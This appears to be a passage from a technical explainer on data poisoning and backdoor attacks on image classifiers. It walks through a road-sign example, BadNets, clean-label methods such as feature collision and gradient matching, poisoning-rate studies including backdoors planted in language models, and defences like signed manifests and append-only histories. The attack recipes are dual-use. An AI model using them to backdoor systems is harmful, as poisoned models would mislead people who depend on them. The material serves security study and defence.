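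Unlike the easier attacks, poisoning continues to have an effect after the intruder is removed, because a company won't replace a poisoned classifier unless it suspects something. It also takes little extra effort for someone who is already inside. Relabelling 500 rows takes very little time if the stolen account can write to the label table.

People who take the threat seriously can add that one would expect no known cases if nobody logs changes to training data. That is a good reason not to treat the public record as a count of attacks, and the Microsoft case supports it, but missing logs aren't evidence that poisoning happened. The sceptical view seems right about most intruders, who want money or information. The more worrying intruders are those who would benefit from a particular mistake, such as someone who wants a face-recognition system to miss him, and they might find the wait worthwhile.

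Grosse and colleagues also surveyed 271 people working with AI in 2023 about how much access outsiders have in practice. Of these, 71.6% said third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was publicly accessible. Only 4.7% gave third parties access to both the training data and the inputs of the deployed model, the access an attacker needs to plant a backdoor and then trigger it.

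Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the assumptions in academic papers. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning to reduce accuracy, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacks altered between 10% and 30%, and in the rest they altered less than 10%. Grosse and colleagues used the share of training data from public sources as a guide to how much an outsider could alter. Companies rarely took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, and tended to take either none or a large part of it from them.

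This is a fair criticism of the research, but it applies more to publishers than to intruders. The survey asked about access that companies grant, which excludes the unintended access an intruder uses. The Microsoft storage account would probably have counted as inaccessible, because Wiz says it appeared completely private to anyone who inspected its settings. An intruder with write access to the whole store is also not limited to the public share of the data. They could alter 15,000 of the road-sign team's 50,000 pictures as easily as 500, though somebody would be more likely to notice the larger change.

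### Separating readers from writers

The simplest control is to give each account only the access its work requires. On the road-sign team, the training job needs to read every picture but not change any. The import program needs to add pictures but not overwrite old ones. Annotators need write access to the label table but not to the image files.

Microsoft similarly recommends limiting each SAS token to the smallest possible set of files, making it read-only or write-only where that is enough, and letting it expire within an hour. A read-only link to the public models would have let people download them but not overwrite them or see anyone's backups.

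Some accounts must have write access, though, and an intruder may steal one of them. The maintainer of a public dataset needs a token that can update it, so some of the tokens Lanyado found would have been dangerous even with separate roles. Write-only access also allows poisoning, because a thief who can't view the images can still add some. An administrator who can change permissions can bypass all these restrictions.

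### Keeping every version

In an append-only history, nobody can edit or erase an earlier entry. If someone overwrites a stop-sign picture, the store keeps the old file, adds the new one as a later version, and records the time and the account responsible. Relabelling a row or deleting a picture also adds an entry. After an intrusion, the team can list every change made through the stolen account.

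In May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners recommend keeping a cryptographically signed, append-only record of changes so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. They also advise teams that permanently resize or crop an image to store the result as a new entry and document the change.

One way to protect such a record is to link its entries by their hashes. If eₙ is the nth change and H is a hash function, each entry also stores

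hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Changing entry 40 changes h₄₀ and the hash of every later entry. An intruder who controls the whole record could recalculate all those hashes, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter record that still looks consistent. The team can detect both if it keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't reach.

A record of changes doesn't show which ones were malicious. If annotators enter thousands of labels a week, 500 false ones under an annotator's name may go unnoticed. The record also misses changes made elsewhere, such as to copies on a training machine's own disk. The NSA accepts that a team may need to remove older material that is no longer relevant, but anyone with permission to do that could also remove evidence.

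### Signing a manifest and keeping it elsewhere

An intruder can restore an old signed manifest if the team keeps its manifests in the training store. Suppose the team finds 500 bad pictures in version 11 of its dataset, removes them and signs version 12. An intruder who restores the files and manifest of version 11 brings back the bad pictures, and the signature is still valid. If the team keeps the manifest outside the store, along with a note of which version is current, the restored dataset will fail the check.

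The NSA advises verifying the database's certificate whenever a training run accesses the database. If the check fails, the team should abort the run and audit the whole database. The road-sign team would also have to include the cached copies in the check.

A signature cannot reveal changes made before signing. If an intruder relabels pictures on Monday and a script signs the dataset on Friday, the signature will show only that nobody has changed the data since Friday. Automatic signing also requires a program to have access to the secret key. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents collected credentials from the company's servers, and a signing key stored on a similar server could be stolen the same way. With hash lists for images on the web, a picture may also fail to match its hash because an honest website owner changed it.

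### Going back to a clean version

With a full history, a team can restore the dataset as it was before an attack, which works well if the team knows when the attack began. Hugging Face could identify the day the intruder arrived, but a company that discovers a link has been open for three years may not know which version to trust.

Rolling back also removes legitimate additions. If the road-sign team has added 500 pictures a week for the past 40 weeks, and the intruder may have had access throughout, then 20,000 of its 50,000 pictures are in doubt. The team has to discard or recheck them, then clear the caches and retrain the classifier.

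The table follows one change, the relabelling of 500 stop signs as "speed limit 60", when different people make it.

| Who makes the change | Separate roles | Append-only history | Signed manifest outside the store | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider using the training job's read-only account | Block it | No change to record | No change to detect | Not needed |
| Outsider using an annotator's account, after signing | Allow it | Shows it as the annotator's work | Check fails before training | Restores the old labels |
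| Outsider using an annotator's account, before signing | Allow it | Shows it as the annotator's work | Check passes | Works once someone finds the change |
| Outsider who controls a training machine and edits its cache | May not apply | No record | Check fails only if it includes the cache | No effect until the team clears the cache |
| Engineer who holds the signing key | Allow it | Shows it as the engineer's work | Check passes | Team has no reason to use it |

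### The insider who signs

The engineer in the last row is the hardest case because they have permission to edit the labels, the edit appears in the history as routine work, and they sign the new version with the proper key. If the team later rolls back after another incident, it may well choose the poisoned version as its last trusted one. An outsider who steals both the engineer's account and the signing key can do the same.

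The NSA warns about insider threats and advises that people sign their own revisions. Signatures would help the team trace the false labels to the engineer, but only once the team had found the labels. Monitoring the finished model's performance may not reveal the attack. The NSA suggests that abrupt, dramatic changes in performance are more likely to indicate an attack, while slow ones usually come from gradual changes in the model's input. A backdoor that lowers clean accuracy from 98% to 97.8% would produce neither pattern.

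Requiring a second person's signature is a stronger defence, as long as that person looks at the pictures. Suppose the engineer hides the 500 false labels in an update of 5,000 pictures, and a colleague checks 50 of them at random. One picture in ten is mislabelled, so the chance of missing all the false labels is about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. If the colleague instead draws the 50 from the full dataset of 50,000, only one in a hundred is mislabelled and the chance rises to about 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. The colleague can sample from the update alone because the version history shows which pictures are new or changed.

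A reviewer can spot a stop sign mislabelled "speed limit 60" by eye. Clean-label poisoning leaves the label correct, so the reviewer sees a stop sign labelled "stop" and approves it. The team has to rely on statistical methods to find the poisoned images.

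## Inserting images that carry a trigger and a false label

Inserting images that carry a trigger and a false label is called dirty-label poisoning. The false labels make a backdoor much easier to plant, though they are also easier for a reviewer to catch. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's model or alter the training code, and only has to be able to paste one picture onto another.

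### The attack step by step

To plant the yellow-square backdoor, an attacker with write access picks 250 stop-sign pictures, pastes a small square onto the sign in each, and gives them the target label, "speed limit 60". The team then trains as usual, and months later the attacker puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign.

Abbasi and colleagues write T(x; τ) for picture x with trigger τ added. With y′ for the false label, the loss that the team's training algorithm tries to lower becomes

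L(θ) = (1/N) · [ Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σ ℓ(f(T(xⱼ; τ); θ), y′) ]

The first sum runs over the clean pictures and the second over the poisoned ones.

With 250 poisoned pictures among 50,000, the poisoning rate is 0.5%. The attacker can add the 250 as new records, which increases the total number of records, or overwrite existing ones, which leaves the total unchanged.

| | Before the attack | Add 250 doctored copies of stop signs | Overwrite 250 stop signs | Overwrite 250 pictures from all 24 other classes |
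|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 50,000 | 50,250 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Labelled "stop" | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,750 | About 1,990 |
| Labelled "speed limit 60" | 2,000 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Each remaining class | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | About 1,990 |
| Old image files changed | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoning rate | 0% | 0.498% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The last column suits an attacker who wants the square to work on any sign. In all three versions, "speed limit 60" grows by an eighth, and one in nine of its pictures carries the square. An attacker who can also delete files can hide the growth by adding 250 doctored stop signs and deleting 250 genuine "speed limit 60" pictures, which leaves the total and every class count unchanged.

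Adding copies probably also makes the association easier for the model to learn. The same stop sign appears twice in the training data, once plain with the label "stop" and once with a square and the label "speed limit 60", so only the square can explain the different labels. Overwriting the original image removes the plain version needed for this comparison.

### Why training rewards the association

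Most classifiers are trained with a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the listed label. Suppose the road-sign model has already learned ordinary signs and gives the listed label a probability of 98% on each clean picture, for a loss of about 0.02. It still classifies a stop sign with a square as a stop sign, so it gives the listed label "speed limit 60" a probability of perhaps 0.1%, for a loss of about 6.9. The losses then add up to about 1,730 for the 250 poisoned pictures and about 1,000 for the 49,750 clean ones. The poisoned pictures are 0.5% of the data but account for more than 60% of the loss, so training can reduce the loss most by fitting their false labels.

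All 250 pictures contain the same square, so the model can lower that penalty on all of them at once by learning the square instead of memorising each picture.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results for each class. The slope of the loss for one picture, with respect to the weight from pixel j to class k, is

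(pₖ − tₖ) · xⱼ

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k, tₖ is 1 if k is the listed label and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is the pixel's brightness. If a corner pixel is black in every clean picture, xⱼ is zero there and the clean pictures never change the weight. Only the poisoned pictures do, and every one of them pushes the weight towards the target class.

Accuracy on clean pictures barely changes because the corner pixel is still black, so its weight is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the answer. In real road scenes, yellow also appears on other signs and on lorries, so a deep network has to learn the square's shape and position as well as its colour. Some clean pictures may still look slightly like triggered ones, which can reduce accuracy a little.

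### BadNets

The attack comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), where the attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer. Such a company could change the training settings or set the model's parameters by hand, which an intruder with a stolen storage password can't do. Most of the experiments relied on poisoned data, though, so they're still good evidence of what an intruder can do.

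The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, and a neural network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was always dark in the original pictures. They copied a random share of the training images, gave the copies the trigger and a false label, added them to the training set and retrained the network.

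They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On digits with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. In another version, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up in more than 99% of triggered images.

Some of these runs needed a different step size or batch size to converge. An intruder, unlike a malicious trainer, can't change these settings, so the digit results may slightly overstate what an intruder could achieve.

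Gu and colleagues also examined the network's filters, small grids of weights that respond to local patterns in an image. Some filters in the first layer had become dedicated to the trigger, as one would expect if the network learns the trigger as a separate feature rather than memorising the poisoned images.

The second set of experiments used 8,612 photographs of American road signs, grouped into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The attack relabelled stop signs that carried a trigger as speed-limit signs.

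| | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs | Not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues call the poisoned models' average accuracy comparable to the honestly trained model's, which is fair for the yellow square and flower triggers. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy fell by 12 percentage points on speed-limit signs, the class that received the false examples. A team that checked each class separately might have noticed a problem, even without suspecting an attack.

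They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph of one sign shows that a trigger added digitally in training can also work as a physical object, but not how reliably. Abbasi and colleagues report from later studies that physical triggers such as stickers and sunglasses can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

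In another test, the yellow square made the backdoored model choose a random wrong answer, and its accuracy on signs with the square fell to 1.3%. The model trained on clean data also did worse on these signs, at 82.0% instead of 90.0%, perhaps because the square covers part of the sign. Measuring a backdoor's effect carefully therefore requires comparing both models on signs with the trigger.

The backdoor partly survived retraining for another task. Gu and colleagues took a model for American road signs that had a backdoor and retrained only its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a Swedish model built from an American one without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. They could widen the gap by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger, but that requires editing the model itself.

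The trigger's main weakness is that people can see it. Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna (2026), in *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models*, point out that anyone who inspects the training images thoroughly can readily find a fixed square. Their attack, on a model that identifies mushrooms, instead draws a circle within each mushroom in the mushroom's dominant colour.

### The attack on three simple classifiers

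*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* repeats the BadNets attack on logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest, which are all much simpler than neural networks. The first two score an image by adding up weighted pixel values. The random forest combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each dataset. At poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, the attack altered 400, 800 or 1,600 training images, chosen at random from outside the target class. It put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of each image and changed the label to class 0. The altered images replaced the originals. At 20%, this roughly tripled the number of images labelled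 class 0, from about 800 to about 2,400, which anyone who counted the labels would notice.

The table gives clean accuracy first and attack success rate second.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy without poison | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 90.10% / 98.56% | 89.80% / 98.89% | 89.80% / 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 83.30% / 99.61% | 84.15% / 99.56% | 82.85% / 99.56% |
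| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.80% / 100% | 94.45% / 100% | 94.25% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 82.30% / 96.67% | 82.50% / 98.83% | 82.00% / 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 76.15% / 99.28% | 76.40% / 99.50% | 73.35% / 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.55% / 99.22% | 83.85% / 100% | 84.45% / 100% |

The attack succeeded on at least 96.67% of triggered images in every case. Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 16 of the 18 cases, and rose in three of them. The largest loss was 3.3 points, for the SVM on Fashion-MNIST at 20%. The random forest was the most accurate model on clean images and among the easiest to backdoor.

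All the experiments used a single random seed, 42, which fixed the choice of images. With 2,000 test images, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The small differences in accuracy between poisoning rates therefore mean very little, and only repeated runs with other seeds would show which are real. The attack success rates are so high that another seed is unlikely to overturn the main result.

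It is unclear how much of this applies to the road-sign classifier. The square was always in the same corner of a tiny grey picture, which is close to the ideal case for models that give each pixel its own weight, and the evaluation included no neural networks. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 5%, ten times the rate in the road-sign example. The attack already worked almost perfectly at 5%, so the results don't show how low the rate can go before the attack starts to fail.

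### False labels without a trigger

The same evaluation also tested label flipping, which gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images without changing the images themselves. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

| Dataset and model | No poison | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% |
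| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% |

For logistic regression on MNIST, 1,600 flipped labels lowered accuracy by 7.05 points, while 1,600 false labels on images with a white square lowered it by 0.25 points. In the backdoor attack, the square marks every mislabelled image, so the model can treat those images as a special case and still classify the others correctly. Label flipping adds no such mark, so the model can only fit the false labels by distorting what it has learned about ordinary digits.

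The random forest lost at most 0.75 points, even with a fifth of its labels wrong. The wrong labels were scattered over nine other classes, so the correct label still outnumbered each wrong one by a wide margin. This makes random flipping a poor attack on some models, which fits NIST's warning that it may require a large percentage of the samples. The evaluation didn't test an attack that relabels only stop signs, always as "speed limit 60", which would concentrate the damage in one class.

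### Lower poisoning rates

Poisoning rates of 5% to 20% are high compared with those in recent work. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which compares 12 attacks and 16 defences, uses rates from 0.1% to 10%.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports the closest match to the road-sign example. Its experiment used the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour training images, and a neural network called ResNet18. With no defence, 50 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 91.8%, 100 gave 93.6%, 250 gave 96.7% and 500 gave 98.4%. These results suggest that 250 poisoned images among 50,000 can be more than enough, but the method chooses images close to the boundary between classes, and an intruder who picks stop signs at random might need more.

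The attack's success rate depends heavily on the type of trigger. In one set of tests in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), a BadNets patch at a poisoning rate of 0.5% succeeded 99.78% of the time, a faint pattern blended over the whole picture 94.32%, and a trigger that varies with the picture 69.94%.

A higher poisoning rate doesn't always help the attacker. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) tested attacks on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic sign images in 43 classes, and measured their success rates after further training meant to remove the backdoor. When the poisoning rate was lowered from 5% to 0.5%, the success rate of the paper's new attack rose from 74.81% to 84.12%, while that of SSBA, an older attack that gives each picture its own trigger, fell from 90.09% to 61.17%.

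Models that do other tasks have different thresholds. *CIS-BA* (2025) attacked a system that finds objects in video, using a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger, and the attack's success levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), poisoning 0.1% of the data for a model that answers questions about pictures had no effect with any of three image triggers. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that image triggers that had done poorly on a similar model at 1% all worked well at about 5%.

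### Does the number or the share matter?

If the road-sign team collects ten times as many clean pictures, the 250 poisoned ones fall from 0.5% of the data to about 0.05%. Whether that makes the team safer depends partly on how it trains. Let n be the number of poisoned pictures, N the size of the dataset, E the number of epochs, S the number of training steps and B the number of pictures in each batch. The model then sees poisoned pictures

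E · n = S · B · n / N

times in total. If the team always trains for 30 epochs, the model sees them 7,500 times whatever the size of the dataset. If the team instead keeps to 15,000 steps with batches of 100, which is 30 epochs on the original dataset, it gets through only three epochs of the larger one and the model sees them about 750 times. In the first case clean data dilutes the poison only by coming in between, and clean pictures without yellow squares do little to make the model forget the square.

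The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters comes from research on text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

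The attack worked with 250 documents on models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

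*SilentCall* (2026) also suggests that, for language models, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. It planted backdoors in a language model that operates software tools, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The earlier figure of 250 is therefore not a general threshold, and its use in the road-sign example is a coincidence.

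There are good reasons not to apply Souly and colleagues' result directly to images. Each of their poisoned documents contains 400 to 900 fragments of gibberish, and the model learns to predict every fragment, so 250 documents give it at least 100,000 predictions to learn from. A poisoned image of a road sign gives the model one false label each time it is used in training. Their trigger is also an exact string of characters that ordinary text is very unlikely to contain, whereas a yellow square on a road sign looks different depending on distance, angle and light. The researchers tested only a few behaviours, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors.

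Most of the image experiments can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset, because they change the poisoning rate on a dataset of fixed size. When the CIFAR-10 test goes from 500 poisoned images to 50, both fall by a factor of ten, and either could explain the lower success rate.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) separates the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the dataset, for models that learn to match pictures with captions. With 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked equally well whether the dataset had 50,000 examples or three million. With 75, it held up in datasets of up to a million examples but weakened at two and three million. This suggests that the number matters most when the attacker has more than enough poisoned examples, and that dilution begins to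 help the defender when the attacker has only just enough. The evidence is older and concerns a different kind of model, so the exact figures may not apply to a road-sign classifier.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor those models, so theory doesn't give a safe minimum number of poisoned examples. Its experiments include tables of measurements, such as the Abalone dataset, and the attack gets more precise as the poisoned example gets stronger. Pixels have a maximum brightness, which may limit how well the same attack works on images.

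Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that poisoning results are highly sensitive to the details of the test. The same is true of any threshold taken from a single paper, so the road-sign team can't look up a safe percentage. If it mixes a public set containing 500 poisoned signs into a million clean pictures, the poisoning rate is only 0.05%, but 500 is still more than the 300 poisoned examples that worked among three million.

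## Altering images while their labels stay correct

False labels are easy to spot, so an attacker who expects people to check the training data has good reason to leave every label correct and alter only the images, too slightly for a reviewer to notice.

Some attackers can't set the labels, such as an intruder who can write only to the image files. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an outsider could leave altered pictures on the web and wait for someone's data-collection program to pick them up.

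### Feature space

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers from the layer before it into new numbers, and the last layer produces a score for each label. The numbers that enter the last layer are the picture's features, which together give its position in feature space. InceptionV3, a widely used image network, computes 2,048 features for each picture.

Training tends to bring pictures with the same label close together in feature space. Photographs of stop signs taken at noon and at dusk have very different pixels but similar features, so the last layer only has to separate stop signs from everything else. However, two pictures that look identical to a person can also have very different features. Clean-label poisoning is possible because a reviewer judges the pixels, while the last layer receives only the features.

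### Feature collision

The method in *Poison Frogs* aims at one particular picture, called the target. Suppose the attacker wants the road-sign classifier to read one photograph of a stop sign, t, as "speed limit 60". The attacker picks an ordinary picture of a "speed limit 60" sign, the base b, and searches for the picture x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

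The search produces the poison. f(x) is the features of picture x, so ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² is the squared distance between the poison and the stop sign in feature space. Making this distance small gives the two pictures nearly the same features, which is why researchers call the method feature collision. The term ‖x − b‖² is the squared distance between the poison and the base in pixels, and keeping it small makes the poison look like a speed-limit sign. The weight β sets how much appearance counts in the search.

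In a model with only two features, the target might be at (2, 9) and the base at (8, 3), giving a squared feature distance of 6² + 6² = 72. By changing 3,000 of the base image's colour values by 2 each, the attacker moves it to (3, 8). This reduces the squared feature distance to 2 but creates a squared pixel distance of 12,000. With β = 0.001, the sum of the feature distance and β times the pixel distance is 2 + 12 = 14, well below the original 72. With β = 0.01, the sum is 2 + 120 = 122, so the attacker would have to make a smaller change.

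The poison image looks like a speed-limit sign, so the annotator correctly labels it "speed limit 60". But its features put it among the stop signs, so the existing model misclassifies it. When the team retrains the last layer, the boundary moves until the poison is on the "speed limit 60" side. The target photograph, which was never altered or included in the training set, is right beside the poison in feature space and usually ends up on the same side.

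### One poison or fifty

Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning, in which a developer adapts an already trained network to a new task. They retrained only the last layer of InceptionV3 to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each and one poisoned picture. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. The model's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, and its accuracy on other test pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack still succeeded every time when they changed no colour value by more than 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

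These conditions strongly favored the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every picture, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible in transfer learning.

A single poisoned image failed when the researchers trained all of the network's layers. The earlier layers learned to distinguish it from the target image, so its features moved back among those of its own class while the target's stayed where they were. To prevent this, the researchers made about 50 poisoned images from different base images and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. This made it much harder for the network to separate the target from all of them.

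With 50 poisoned images, the attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. When the goal was to have an aeroplane classified as a frog, the attack succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen targets and 70% of those the network had classified with the least confidence. The network was small and trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 small images, so the poisoning rate was only about 0.1%. But it started from parameters already learned on clean data and was retrained for just ten epochs, which made it easier to attack than a model trained from scratch. Some of the blended frogs also looked odd.

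### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on models trained from scratch, which start with random parameters. The method works on the gradient, the list of slopes that the training algorithm uses to adjust each parameter.

If the attacker could add the stop-sign photograph to the training set with the label "speed limit 60", its gradient would push the model towards that answer. A reviewer would notice the label, so the attacker instead alters correctly labelled speed-limit signs until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. Writing gₜ for the gradient of the mislabelled target and gₚ for the sum of the poisons' gradients, the attacker tries to maximise

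(gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ · ‖gₚ‖)

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For a model with two parameters and gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 · 5) = 0.96. If the poisons' gradient and the mislabelled target's gradient were this similar, training on the poisons would change the model almost as if it were training on the mislabelled target.

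Gradients change throughout training, and the attacker can't know the victim's parameters at every step. Geiping and colleagues match the gradients only once, on a trained clean model, and rely on the match carrying over to the victim's training. In one of their tests, it carried over at least partly. The target's gradient and the gradients of the training batches stayed positively aligned throughout training on the poisoned data, whereas with clean data the alignment was negative.

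Their main result is on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They altered 0.05% of the training pictures, changing no colour value by more than 8 out of 255, then trained a ResNet-18 network from scratch. It gave the target image the attacker's label 80% of the time. They trained one model per target, usually with ten targets, so 80% probably means eight successes out of ten. Making the poisoned images took less than four hours on graphics processors.

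The budget is also larger than it sounds, because all the poisoned pictures come from the class the attacker wants the model to choose. An average ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the dataset, so altering 0.05% of ImageNet means altering about half the pictures in one class. In the road-sign store, half a class would be 1,000 pictures. An intruder who can overwrite the whole store could alter that many without much difficulty, but someone who contributes a few pictures to a public collection could hardly do so.

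### Changing the test conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced tests of several clean-label attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time. In their baseline test, feature collision with 50 poisoned images succeeded 92% of the time on a small network retrained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how that success rate changed, with 100 trials in each row.

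| Change to the baseline | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Victim uses a more common training algorithm, with random crops and mirror images | 51% |
| Victim uses ResNet-18 instead of the small network | 4% |
| Attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 | 7% |
| Victim's network first learned from a different dataset | 16% |
| Attacker makes the poisons on a different kind of network from the victim's | 4% |
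| Victim's model sees a mirror image of the target | 7% |

The limit on colour changes matters because some supposedly clean-label poisons were visibly altered. Without the limit, feature collision made one picture of a cat unrecognisable, which a reviewer would have noticed even if the label was technically right.

The mirror-image result suggests that this kind of attack would work poorly on a real stop sign, because a car approaches the sign from changing distances and angles and never takes exactly the photograph that the attacker used. A targeted attack makes more sense where the attacker can submit the same file again, such as a picture uploaded to a moderation system.

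Schwarzschild and colleagues also built a benchmark with the 8-out-of-255 limit. For models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, feature collision succeeded 1.33% of the time and gradient matching 26%. The benchmark averages results over three kinds of network, and the attacker has access to only one of them. When Geiping and colleagues ran the benchmark, gradient matching worked 45% of the time on the network used to make the poisons but only 8% on VGG11, a rather different network. Making the poisons on all three kinds of network raised the VGG11 figure to 35%.

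In the benchmark's transfer-learning test, feature collision's success rate rose from 22% with 25 poisons among 2,500 pictures to 93% with 250, as long as the attacker knew the victim's network. An attacker who can poison a tenth of the data might therefore do well with a method that looks weak at 1%.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object to average success rates altogether. They used gradient matching at a poisoning rate of 1% to try to get 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked in all eight training runs and 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of them.

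The researchers then ranked pictures by how consistently clean models classified them correctly during training. Among planes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 most consistent pictures and 93.83% on the 50 least consistent. The gap can grow when the attacker poisons less of the training data. For dogs, the success rates were 96.3% and 98.8% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but 26.3% and 66.2% at 0.1%. The ranking didn't work reliably on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, perhaps because the models hadn't learned its classes well.

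Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should report results for the hardest targets, since averages exaggerate what an attack can do. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, but it can understate the threat. An attacker who needs only some stop sign to be misread, rather than the one at a particular junction, can pick an easy photograph, such as one with a branch across the sign.

### Backdoors with correct labels

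A backdoor is harder to plant without false labels. If the yellow square is on a genuine speed-limit sign, unlike in BadNets, the model can predict the label from the sign itself, so learning the square does little to improve its predictions.

Until recently, clean-label backdoors needed either many poisoned pictures or a lot of computing to design the trigger. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a much more efficient attack in *Checkerboard*. They added a faint pattern to 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, changing no colour value by more than 10 out of 255. The trained model then gave the attacker's label to 95.72% of test pictures carrying the pattern, and its accuracy on clean pictures didn't fall. Most of the older attacks they tested with 20 poisoned pictures succeeded less than 1% of the time. The new attack had a 74.41% success rate even with one poisoned picture.

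The attack was harder under other conditions. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, gave the attacker's label only 35.77% of the time after training on 20 poisons. On a 100-class selection from ImageNet, the attack reached 83.76% but needed 520 poisons, or 40% of the pictures in the chosen class. The pattern also has to cover the whole test picture, which is easier for an attacker who uploads files to a classifier than for one who puts a sticker on a stop sign.

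### Face-spoofing detection

Some face-recognition systems first check whether the camera is pointed at a live person or a photograph of one. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried to make such a check accept one chosen spoof, a picture of a face shown on a screen.

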